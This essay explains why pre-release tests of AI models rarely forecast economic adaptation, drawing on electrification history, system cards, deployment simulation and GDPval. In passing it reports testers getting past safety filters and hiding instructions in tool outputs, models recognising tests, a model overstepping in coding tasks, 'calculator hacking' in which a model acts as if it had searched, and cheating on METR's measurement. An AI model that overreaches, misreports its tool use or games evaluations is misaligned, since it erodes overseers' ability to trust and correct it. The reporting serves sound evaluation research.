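# Why Tests of AI Models Before Release Rarely Track How the Economy Adapts

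## What release tests measure and how economies adapt

Before an AI company releases a new model, it tests the model and sometimes lets outsiders test it too. These pre-deployment evaluations, or release tests, measure what the model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it answers exam questions correctly or refuses to help someone make a weapon. The developer usually publishes the results alongside the model in a system card, a document that also describes the model's safeguards.

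Many of the consequences people care about come later and depend on how people respond to the technology. A law firm with a cheap and competent drafting tool may hire fewer juniors, cut its fees or take on work it used to turn away. Its rivals then respond, and law schools eventually change what they teach. Second-order economic adaptation means these changes in jobs, prices, firms, skills and institutions that follow when people reorganise around a technology, as distinct from the technology's immediate output. How far anyone can forecast these changes on the day of release is partly an empirical question, because economists and governments have made such forecasts for decades and later researchers have checked some of them.

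### Immediate effects and later ones

The talk of "orders" comes from the literature on AI evaluation. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) call a system's immediate outputs its first-order effects and the longer-term consequences of its deployment its second-order effects. Third-order effects are broader changes in society. Economic adaptation falls under both the second and third orders, since a new hiring practice at one firm and a new labour market differ mainly in scale. The paper also sorts evaluation methods by the questions they can answer. Benchmarking, which scores a model on a fixed set of tasks, can show how often the model is right and how fast it runs. Trials with users can show whether a firm should expect a productivity gain. Learning how such gains will transform different kinds of employment over time requires programme evaluation, which studies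 the tool in its real setting. *Reality Check* is a position paper, and its sorting is an argument rather than a finding, but it is hard to dispute on this point because benchmarks don't include employers.

Testing hiring software before release can measure its immediate effect but miss how people respond to it. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes an illustrative case in which a rail operator wants a system to rank applicants for safety-critical control jobs. The immediate effect is a ranked list, which a tester can check in advance for accuracy and bias. But the list also determines which applications staff see first, and staff who are short of time may just take the names at the top. Measurements of the model alone do not capture this. If the example continued, applicants might learn what the system rewards,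 someone might sell them a course in it, and the operator might cut its recruitment team.

A test for dangerous chemistry knowledge is a good test if it detects that knowledge, even if it does not predict how the economy will adapt. Capability results also show how far adaptation can go, at least for a while, because no insurer will reorganise its claims department around a system that cannot read a claim form. But a high score should not be read as a forecast that such changes will happen.

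### The channels of adaptation

If a tool makes a service cheaper to provide and the seller cuts the price, customers may buy more of it, perhaps enough that the trade needs as many workers as before. If they do not buy more, they spend the savings on something else, which creates jobs in trades with no obvious connection to the tool.

Tasks also move between people and machines. A job is a bundle of tasks, and a new machine takes some away, changes the value of those that remain and often adds new ones. The economic historian Paul David (2000) gives the example of the business letter in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*. Once the letter-writer had a personal computer, producing a letter also involved style sheets, equipment faults, file servers and electronic archives. The typing got faster, but the letter may have cost more to produce.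 David grants that this was surely not the average experience, but timing only the typing would have missed the added cost wherever it occurred.

Economies also adapt through complementary investment, the spending on new processes, skills and organisation that a technology needs before it pays off. David writes that a far-reaching technology needs new plant and equipment, new skills, new forms of organisation and of legal property, new regulation and even new habits of mind. He expects all this to take "decades, rather than years". Firms also start with the easier changes. In his account of the 1980s, companies put personal computers where they fitted most easily, which improved the range of services on offer but left the structure of work much as it was.

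Finally, new firms and regulators respond. A new firm can build around the technology from the start because it has no old equipment to protect, and a new product can replace the one being assessed. In the 1970s office managers bought dedicated word-processing machines. By the mid-1980s personal computers were displacing them, partly because independent software companies kept finding new uses for the general-purpose machine, while the makers of word processors had kept their software proprietary. An analyst in 1978 could have measured the word processor's abilities exactly and still misjudged the market. Governments can also license a technology, restrict it, subsidise it or change who is liable for the harm it causes, and each of these changes the effects of the other channels.

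### One test result and three employment outcomes

A small calculation shows how much the demand channel alone can do. Suppose 100 workers produce a service and AI halves the labour that each unit needs. Labour is the only cost, wages stay put, and the whole saving passes into the price, so the price halves as well. Let *e* be the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If *e* is constant, halving the price multiplies the quantity sold by 2^*e*. Each unit now takes half the labour, which gives

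employment = 100 × 0.5 × 2^*e*

| Elasticity *e* | Quantity sold, against before | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 times | 50 |
| 1 | 2.00 times | 100 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times | about 141 |

At best, a release test supplies the 0.5, which is the same in every row. The same test score therefore fits a trade that loses half its workers, one that loses none and one that grows by two-fifths. The difference depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. A more exact test would not help much in predicting whether employment rises or falls either. If AI cuts the labour per unit to a fraction *k* of what it was, employment comes to 100 × *k*^(1−*e*), which is below 100 when *e* is less than one and above 100 when *e* is more than one, for any *k* below one. Demand therefore sets the direction of the change, and a more capable model only makes the change larger.

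The result also depends on how much of the cost is labour and how much of the saving reaches customers. If labour makes up half the cost of the service and the other half does not change, halving the labour lowers the price by only a quarter. At an elasticity of 1.5, sales then rise by 54 per cent and employment falls from 100 to 77, whereas in the first version of the example it rose to 141. Keeping all 100 workers would now require an elasticity of about 2.4. The numbers are the same if labour is the only cost but the firm keeps half the saving as profit, so the strength of competition in the trade matters as much as its technology.

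This forecast is conditional on its stated assumptions. It leaves out wages, time and any new services people might invent. It is useful because it shows which quantities to measure, most of which are not properties of the model.

### How long factories took to use electricity

Most conspicuously, the formula leaves out time. The standard example of delay comes from Paul David's 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Economists were then puzzling over Robert Solow's 1987 remark: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David replied that the electric motor had once looked just as disappointing.

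*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how one engine drove the machines in a steam-powered factory. The engine turned long iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room.

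Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. Initially, they replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts. In 1891 the engineer Louis Bell compared the cost of turning shafts by steam and by motor. Electricity was usually cheaper for small amounts of power, while steam was still cheaper in large plants. The comparison was sound within its limits and resembled a benchmark, because it kept the shafts and machines the same and changed only the source of power.

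It did not go very far. From the 1890s some factories adopted "group drive", in which a separate motor turned a short shaft for each cluster of machines. Coal savings of 20 to 25 per cent were typical. But fuel made up only about half a per cent to three per cent of the cost of production, so even a saving of a quarter came to less than one per cent of costs. The larger gain arrived with "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. Managers could now put machines in the order of the work, and with the shafts gone overhead cranes could run anywhere in the building. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. (These were the manufacturers' own estimates, and people who speak at technical meetings tend to be the ones with a success to report.)

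To get that gain, a firm had to rebuild much of its factory. It needed new wiring, a new floor plan and far more motor capacity, often five to seven times what group drive required, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak load. Ideally it also needed a new single-storey building, which could be lightly built because the walls no longer had to bear heavy shafting. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute most of the delay to old plants that still worked and were not worth scrapping. Regional utilities supplied cheap power only after about 1914, and conditions did not favour investment in new factories until the 1920s.

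Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909, just over half in 1919 and about 78 per cent in 1929. Productivity growth picked up later and more abruptly. American manufacturing output relative to the labour and capital used had grown by less than one per cent a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than five per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. This surge came nearly forty years after the first motor was installed in a factory.

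Attribution here means establishing how much of the surge electricity produced and how much came from other causes. Even with seventy years of hindsight, David and Wright do not credit electricity with all of it. They have good evidence that something general was at work, because productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major groups of industries, and output per unit of capital rose along with electrification. But they also give weight to changes in the labour market. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, the hourly industrial wage rose 50 to 70 per cent relative to prices in about a decade, and employers became choosier and kept their workers longer.

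AI will not necessarily take forty years as well. A model that arrives over the internet needs no single-storey building, so that part of the wait may vanish, but skills, job descriptions and law may still take time to change. The episode supports the claim that delay comes from a technology's complements, which a test of the technology alone does not measure.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the Lucas critique

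Even if adaptation is slow, it is difficult to wait and correct what goes wrong. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. People could control a technology in its early stages, but they know too little about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". The Collingridge dilemma applies to release tests because a developer can change course most easily just before release, when there is the least evidence about adaptation.

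Leaded petrol illustrates the late stage. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* (Wilson and Horrocks, 2008) recounts how New Zealand took more than two decades to get rid of it, despite research at home and abroad on the harm lead does to children's minds. The paper suggests that one reason was successful lobbying by the company that supplied the additive. The case also shows that the dilemma can excuse the authorities too easily, since by then they knew about the harm. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* makes the same point about a series of hazards. Nobody could have foreseen some of the harmful consequences, but in many cases the authorities ignored warnings, including loud and late ones.

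Collingridge recommended ways of coping with poor forecasts rather than more effort at prediction. Genus and Stirling stress the parts of his work that later writers tend to overlook, such as keeping several technical options open, preferring systems whose errors do little damage, and managing entrenchment before it sets in.

The Lucas critique concerns the forecasts themselves. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas observed that statistical models of the economy record how people acted under the policies of the time. People act differently when policy changes, so "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". In the textbook example, past data showed low unemployment in years of high inflation, but this relationship held only while governments did not try to exploit it. If a government lets prices rise to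 create jobs, workers and firms come to expect the higher inflation and build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear.

Lucas thought this problem was only occasionally significant for short-term forecasting but fatal for comparing one policy with another. He was writing about government policy, so extending his argument to a new technology is reasoning by analogy, though the analogy seems fair. The elasticity in the example above would most likely come from records of how customers responded to modest price changes before AI. Those records cannot show whether customers would respond in the same way to a price that halves, from sellers who have reorganised.

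### Five things one might forecast

One might try to forecast at least five things about how an economy adapts to a technology: the direction of a change, who it affects, its size, its timing, and the new institutions or uses that grow up around the technology. A forecast may be right about one of these and wrong about another, so the question of whether anyone can forecast adaptation is too coarse.

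Electrification shows how unevenly these can turn out. On direction the engineers did well. By 1904, Devine reports, most observers expected individual motors to take over nearly all large machine tools, and they were right. They also had a reasonable idea of who would be affected first: clothing, textiles and printing led the way, for the visible reason that those trades needed cleanliness and steady speed. (The modern counterpart is the exposure score, an estimate of the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up.)

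Predictions about the size of the gains were worse. Salesmen promised savings of 20 to 60 per cent on the coal bill, but buyers gained more in other ways. Predictions about timing were worse still. One enthusiast in 1904 felt "perfectly confident" that even very small machines would soon have their own motors, yet other engineers were still vigorously defending group drive as late as 1926.

New institutions and uses are the oddest of the five, because predictions about them can be strikingly accurate. In 1895, a speaker at an engineers' meeting expected small electric cranes to revolutionise the handling of materials, years before most factories had the clear headroom to run them. But the high-wage, low-turnover employment that David and Wright find in the electrified factories of the 1920s owed a great deal to a war and to immigration laws, which even the most thorough study of motors would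 not have revealed.

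## What developers test before release: GPT-5.6 and the European code of practice

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models the company released in the summer of 2026: Sol, the strongest, and two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna. The card is long, reports many unflattering results, and includes tests by several outside groups. If developers test for economic adaptation at all, the card should show some evidence of it.

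### What OpenAI tested in GPT-5.6

| Subject | What the testers did | A result for Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content | Asked for it with hard prompts, and simulated ordinary use | Forecast of forbidden sexual content in 0.07 per cent of replies, against 0.05 per cent for GPT-5.5 |
| Attacks on the model | Tried to talk it out of its rules, and hid instructions in the output of its tools | Scored 0.91 against instructions hidden in search and function calls; GPT-5.4 scored 0.70 |
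| Health advice | Graded answers to patients and clinicians | 60.5 out of 100 on clinicians' uses, up from 51.8 for GPT-5.5 |
| Factual errors | Replayed conversations in which users had reported a mistake | Slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 |
| Unwanted actions | Watched for deception, lost data and steps the user had not asked for | Serious overreach in coding work more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely |
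| Biological and chemical weapons | Set problems in virology, laboratory protocols and protein design | 55.5 per cent on virology questions, where a strong expert gets about 31 |
| Cyberattacks | Set hacking puzzles and searches for flaws in real software | 96.7 per cent on the puzzles, but no complete attack on well-defended software |
| AI research | Set debugging and model-training tasks | Solved only some of 41 bugs that had held up OpenAI's researchers |
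| Safeguards | Tried to get past the filters around the model | The UK AI Security Institute got past the cyber filters in every round |

OpenAI also checks whether the model treats users with typically male and female names differently, and whether it asks for confirmation when operating a user's computer. None of the tests concerns employment, prices in the wider economy or how organisations change.

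A few passages come near the subject of economic adaptation. OpenAI estimates the cost of running the models on some of the biology tests, but that is the price of the model itself. One of its three priority scenarios for cyberattacks is a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking, so it considers economic loss when an attacker causes it. In a passage about coding agents, the company also mentions that the model has significantly accelerated its own development work. This is an effect of a release on an organisation, observed at one firm, but OpenAI gives it only one sentence and doesn't quantify it.

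The AI research tests come closest to a labour-market test. The 41 bugs were real, and experienced researchers had needed hours or days to fix them. An economist could read the results as a rough measure of how much of a research engineer's job the model can do. OpenAI uses them to assess whether AI could greatly speed up the development of further AI, and it places all three models below its threshold for concern.

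OpenAI also makes one forecast about adaptation without testing it. The company thinks GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so releasing it widely gives defenders a chance to repair their systems first, though that chance may shrink as models improve. The tests bear on what the model can do, but the forecast also depends on whether hospitals and town councils have the staff and money to install repairs before attackers arrive, which no test covers. When the UK AI Security Institute ran a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, Sol completed it in 7 of 10 attempts, against 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The institute concluded that Sol could attack small, weakly protected networks, such as those without active defences, and warned that real networks are larger and more complex than the simulated ones.

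OpenAI chose these subjects based on its Preparedness Framework, its internal policy for tracking capabilities that create new risks of severe harm. The three tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. Much of the rest of the card covers how the model behaves in everyday use.

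Judging by their headings, newer system cards follow the same pattern. The table of contents in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) lists safe replies, robustness, health, factual errors, alignment, monitoring and the Preparedness assessment. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) begins with the company's internal use of the models, then covers biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses that card under twenty headings, none of them about economics, but he deliberately skips anything that looks as expected.

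Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, covers similar topics. The summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 begins with weapons, automated AI research, alignment and cyberattacks. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), on the November successors, again has headings for biology, cyberattacks and agent safety, along with malicious influence campaigns. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), claims that the new models cost less than the old ones and helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. These economic claims are selling points rather than test results. The evidence on Anthropic is weaker than the evidence on GPT-5.6, because headings and summaries can leave things out, and it doesn't establish that Anthropic tests nothing economic.

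### How deployment simulation works

Many of the tests in these cards use prompts chosen for their difficulty, so the scores do not show how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. Models can also recognise a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-5.2 sort conversations into tests and real use. The copies identified at least 98.9 per cent of the conventional tests in every group, and mistook only about 5 per cent of real conversations for tests.

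The paper, which OpenAI published in June 2026, describes a way round both problems:

1. Take recent conversations with the old model, pick users' messages at random, and keep each conversation up to the chosen message. Throw away whatever came after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit over the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
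4. Fix the instructions for an AI grader, count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs, and treat that rate as a forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare.

The fifth step makes it possible to check whether the forecast was accurate, which a benchmark score alone does not. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For one of these, GPT-5.4, they froze their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. The forecasts covered 20 categories of misbehaviour, from forbidden sexual content to deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The test was not quite clean, because the forecasts included a change they had made to the method after the model came out.

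Among categories of forbidden content whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92 per cent). OpenAI's older method, which compares models on prompts that had previously caused trouble, was right in 7 of 13 (54 per cent), about the same as chance. When misaligned actions are included, the simulation's accuracy is 84 per cent.

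Thirteen cases is a small sample, and nobody knows on the day of release which categories will change by a factor of 1.5. For an evaluator who must forecast all 20 categories, the results are much weaker. Williams and colleagues compared their GPT-5.4 forecasts with the simple assumption that every rate stays where it was under the previous model. The simulation had the smaller error in 11 of 20 categories but was no better on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed a lot and in 3 of the 9 that did not. They had preregistered the hypothesis that simulation would beat the assumption of unchanged rates, and they report that the data did not support it.

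Across 60 pairs of categories and releases, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This figure probably overstates how good the forecasts were. Some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others and stay that way from one model to the next, which raises the correlation for any sensible method, including the simplest one.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how reliable the method is in its present form. But the behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1, and when they ran their audit on a simulation of that release, they found that it would have caught the problem in advance.

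### Changes in users and flaws in the simulation

Forecasts like these can fail for two reasons. Users may send different messages to the new model, or the simulation may fail to reproduce the setting in which the model really works. Williams and colleagues separate the two. Write r(A→B) for the rate of some misbehaviour when model A answers messages that users originally sent to model B, and r(A) for its rate in real use. They forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour from messages sent to GPT-5.2, so the ratio of forecast to outcome splits into two parts:

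r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

In the first bracket, only the messages differ. In the second, the messages come from the same release, so any gap comes from the simulation. The second bracket accounted for most of the error in the worst forecasts. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The authors suspect that the main cause was a technical difference, since fixed, between the system that generated the test replies and the one that serves customers.

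This finding is only limited evidence that users don't change much between models, because it covers one step between models and measures only how changes in users' messages affect the rate of misbehaviour. A paralegal who used to ask ChatGPT for synonyms and now gives it whole contracts has adapted a great deal, but the rate of forbidden content may not change at all. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't cover a step-change in what models can do, which is when one would expect people to reorganise their work.

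The method holds users' earlier messages fixed and stops after one reply, so it doesn't show how a person responds to an answer from the better model. In preliminary experiments, however, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. The sample includes only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, software that calls the models through OpenAI's programming interface (the API), the coding agent Codex, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Most of these exclusions have good privacy or practical reasons, but the sample still leaves out much of the traffic in which economic change would first appear. For example, a firm that rebuilds its claims department around a model will probably do so through Enterprise or the API.

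A separate experiment on coding agents used about 120,000 internal Codex sessions by OpenAI's own staff. These sessions are hard to replay because the agent changes files and calls outside services, and the replay has to imitate both. Another model therefore simulated the tools, using the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to outside services. A model asked to tell the real session from the simulated one picked the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, where perfect imitation would give 50. So OpenAI can simulate a programmer's working environment quite convincingly for the length of a task, but simulating the company that employs the programmer would be a different problem.

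OpenAI used the method for GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI has checked its forecasts less regularly. For GPT-5.6, it wanted to compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what had happened, but it had changed its simulation too much for a fair comparison. It promises to prioritize such comparisons in future cards. Evidently, a company can easily fail to carry out a predictive audit, a study that compares earlier written predictions with what happened, even when it makes the forecast, owns the data and controls the measurement.

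### The European code of practice

Regulators partly influence what developers test. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to meet them. The code's chapter on safety and security covers "systemic" risks, which the Act defines to include harms to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale.

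The appendices divide these risks into two groups. Signatories must assess four "specified" risks for every model the chapter covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. None of the four is economic. Developers identify any other risks themselves, and the code lists examples to consider, including "economic security", the environment, democratic processes and the concentration of power. If a developer decides that a model poses a systemic risk to economic security, it must assess and manage that risk, but it may also consider the question and decide that the model doesn't.

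The appendices also give at least 20 business days as adequate evaluation time for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Four weeks is a reasonable amount of time to find out whether a model can help someone culture a virus, but economic adaptation usually takes longer. Electric motors took decades to change factories, and even a very quick adaptation, such as an employer cancelling next year's graduate intake, would mostly fall outside those four weeks. The code also requires developers to monitor models after release, but its evaluation rules cover what a model can do and is inclined to do.

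### What 186 release reports contain

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider group of developers than OpenAI and Anthropic. It examines 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by outsiders. It scores each on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 enough detail to understand the result. Two annotators independently scored a subset of 390 items to check agreement. The paper also draws on interviews with ten people from companies and non-profit organisations that develop models.

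Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations 2.64. Part of that gap comes from how the sample was chosen. The researchers found outside papers by searching for these seven subjects, so the papers were bound to discuss them, but they included developers' reports whether or not those covered the subjects. This difference does not affect the trend within developers' reports. Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, and Meta, which had evaluated bias in detail for its earlier models, mentioned it only vaguely in its latest release. Only 8 per cent of release reports mentioned data and moderation labour at all.

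Reuel and colleagues use "labour" to mean the people who help to make the model. Their categories come from an earlier taxonomy that separates properties of a model from effects on people and society. They exclude the second group, which includes inequality, the concentration of authority and effects on work, because developers control the first group and can often assess it without knowing how anyone will use the model. So the largest survey of what release reports leave out does not measure how often developers report effects on employment. Its scores show only whether a report contains an evaluation and how fully the report describes it, not how good the evaluation is.

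The interviews are more useful for explaining gaps. One company employee told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies were silent about their environmental impact because the subject had become touchy and they did not want to look bad. A third interviewee said that no meaningful evaluation exists for most of these subjects and that designing one takes an enormous amount of time.

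### Why the tests leave out economic adaptation

On this evidence, lack of time is one of the weaker explanations for why tests before release rarely track how the economy adapts, though it is the most obvious. Four weeks is too short to observe adaptation but long enough to write a forecast. OpenAI already forecasts misbehaviour among the public, which it also cannot observe before release.

Deployment simulation needs a record of past behaviour, an easy way to rerun it with the new model in place, and a measure of the outcome in the same units. OpenAI has all three for misbehaviour but not for employment. Employers and statistical offices hold the employment records, and nobody can run an insurance company again with a different model. Williams and colleagues also tried their method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a researcher without OpenAI's logs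 would have to. Across three models, the forecasts missed by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using the company's own recent data. That is not bad, but it only covers misbehaviour in chat, and no public collection shows what a firm did with the answers.

Attributing changes in employment to a particular model may be harder still. Even in OpenAI's own logs, the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between models, partly because the company kept adjusting its systems. Labour markets are far noisier, and models now follow one another quickly. OpenAI published its GPT-5.6 card on July 9, the GPT-6 Astra card eight weeks later and the GPT-6.2 card eleven weeks after that. If an accounting firm changes its hiring plans the next spring, it would be hard to tell which release was responsible, and it may well be that no single release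 was. This is a good argument against expecting a separate employment forecast for every model, but a weaker one against a forecast for AI models as a group.

The law is part of the remaining explanation for why developers rarely test how the economy adapts. Signatories to the European code must assess four risks, none of them economic, and the interviews suggest that compliance is one of the few reliable reasons to fund an evaluation. But developers also test subjects outside the required list when these matter to them or their customers. The GPT-5.6 card, for example, includes tests of health advice, factual errors and bias related to users' names.

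Incentives fit that pattern fairly well. The best evidence is the decline in environmental reporting, because developers had shown they could do it and then did less of it. Ten interviews about other subjects are weak grounds for extending this to employment, where the commercial incentive could point either way. A forecast that a model will save customers money helps to sell it, but a forecast that it will put their staff out of work could bring bad publicity. OpenAI publishes GDPval, a benchmark of real work tasks, so it doesn't avoid the subject entirely. Developers seem more likely to report only the favorable economic effects.

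A developer may also be less able to act on an economic forecast than on a security flaw. When OpenAI's automated testing found an attack that got past the safeguards in 10 per cent of hacking tasks, engineers changed the safeguards and the figure for that attack fell to zero. Suppose a test had correctly shown that GPT-5.6 would cut the hiring of junior translators by a tenth. OpenAI could delay the model, raise its price or refuse translation work, but a competitor would probably sell much the same service, and cheaper translation benefits everyone who buys it. So it makes sense that such a result would not decide whether a model goes on sale, but colleges that train translators and ministries that pay for retraining could still act on it.

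Missing data and the difficulty of attribution seem to limit how good any forecast could be. Law, incentives and the lack of an obvious remedy explain why developers do not attempt even a rough one.

### Whether release tests should cover more

People who defend narrow tests can argue that developers have limited time before release and that some harms are both severe and hard to undo. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, employers and governments can't repair the harm by adapting later, whereas a fall in translators' wages leaves them time to respond. The developer is also best placed to prevent harms like the pathogen. Even narrow tests are already hard. OpenAI reports that METR, a research group that measures the length of software tasks AI models can complete on their own, found so much cheating by Sol that it did not consider its own measurement robust. Predicting how the world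 will use a model would add a lot of work for testers who can't yet reliably measure its abilities.

Requiring an economic forecast as a condition of release could even do harm. The developer would give the regulator a number, but it would rest mostly on an assumption about customers, as in the earlier example of a service that needs half as much labour.

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), the position paper that sorts AI's effects into orders, argues that tests centred on the model do not give people deciding whether to use AI in schools, hospitals or firms the evidence they need about its consequences. A defender of narrow tests can agree but reply that this evidence has to come from the places where people use the system, so adding a chapter to the system card would not supply it. In effect, both sides accept the same limits on what release tests can measure, but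 they disagree about who should pay to collect the remaining evidence.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, challenges the idea that economic harms are mild and reversible. It argues that economies and states have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, that need weakens, and people may gradually, and perhaps permanently, lose influence over the institutions they live under. This could happen without any model misbehaving, even if every release passed every test in the table above and each firm that replaced its staff made a reasonable decision.

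If they are right, severity is no longer a reason to leave economic effects out. But their case is based on mechanisms rather than measurements, and it can be disputed. Governments can tax and redistribute, voters keep their votes, and people may go on preferring human work in more fields than predicted. Even someone who accepts the whole argument may doubt that a release test is the right tool. The danger they describe builds up over many models from many companies, and any one model would contribute so little that a test of whether it would disempower anyone by itself would always come out negative.

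The AI self-improvement category partly answers that objection. Faster AI research is also a cumulative effect that depends on how organisations use a model, yet OpenAI has given it a threshold based on capability. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model the company released externally to reach the High level, and OpenAI strengthened its monitoring as a result. A similar threshold for economic effects is conceivable. Once models could do a large share of the work in an occupation, the developer would have to publish what it knows about their use there and give outside economists access to the data. This rule would require a credible measure of how much of the work a model can do, but not a forecast of employment.

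## Testing real work tasks before release: GDPval

GDPval is OpenAI's attempt to test models on work that people are paid to do. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) point out that figures on adoption and growth show the effects of AI only after they have happened, and cite David's work on the electric motor as evidence of how long those effects can take to appear. They propose measuring what models can do on economically valuable tasks, so that people can judge the models' economic relevance before most firms have adopted them.

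### How OpenAI built and graded the tasks

GDPval covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and concierges, in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US GDP. These are the occupations in each sector with the largest total pay among those whose work is at least 60 per cent digital. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, at least 30 for each occupation. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a human expert's finished work. Reviewers checked each task about five times. The average task takes an expert around seven hours, though a few take weeks.

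Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, describe one of them. An account manager at a manufacturer of medical equipment must prepare a quote for a prospective client. The model gets the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices. It has to search the web for the World Health Organization standards that apply, and return the quote as an Excel file. A professional from the same occupation then compares the model's file with the human expert's, without being told which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie. A comparison takes over an hour on average. In the main experiment each model attempted each of 220 tasks three times and three people graded every attempt, so a quote like this one would receive nine verdicts per model. (The blinding was imperfect, since Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.)

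Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the original test. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. By December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 70.9 per cent, a result that Arora (2025) discusses in *GDPVAL*. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 per cent by February 2026, with 60 per cent wins and 14 per cent ties.

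Later scores come from adapted versions and similar tests, and they are harder to interpret. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a version that compares models only with one another, so it can rank them but can't show how any of them compares with a human professional. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which means a judge would prefer Astra's work about 44 times in 100. Astra also took 24 steps per task, compared with Sol's 45, so its lower score may reflect how long it worked as much as what it could do.

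Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) combines tests in finance, coding, law and tax, and weights each field by its sector's share of US GDP. Together, the four sectors make up 15.3 per cent of GDP. Claude Fable 5.2 led on 21 November 2026 with 70 per cent. Because the scores come from a few sets of test questions, this does not mean that AI can do 70 per cent of the work in those sectors. Vals AI calls the weighting a "vast oversimplification". In September it replaced one coding test with a harder one, and the scores fell although no model had become worse.

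### What the medical-equipment quote leaves out

GDPval starts after someone has found the client and worked out what the hospital needs, and it stops before anyone has to take the blame, and perhaps pay, for equipment that doesn't meet the standard. To write a real quote, the account manager may also have to ask the warehouse about stock and a superior about a discount.

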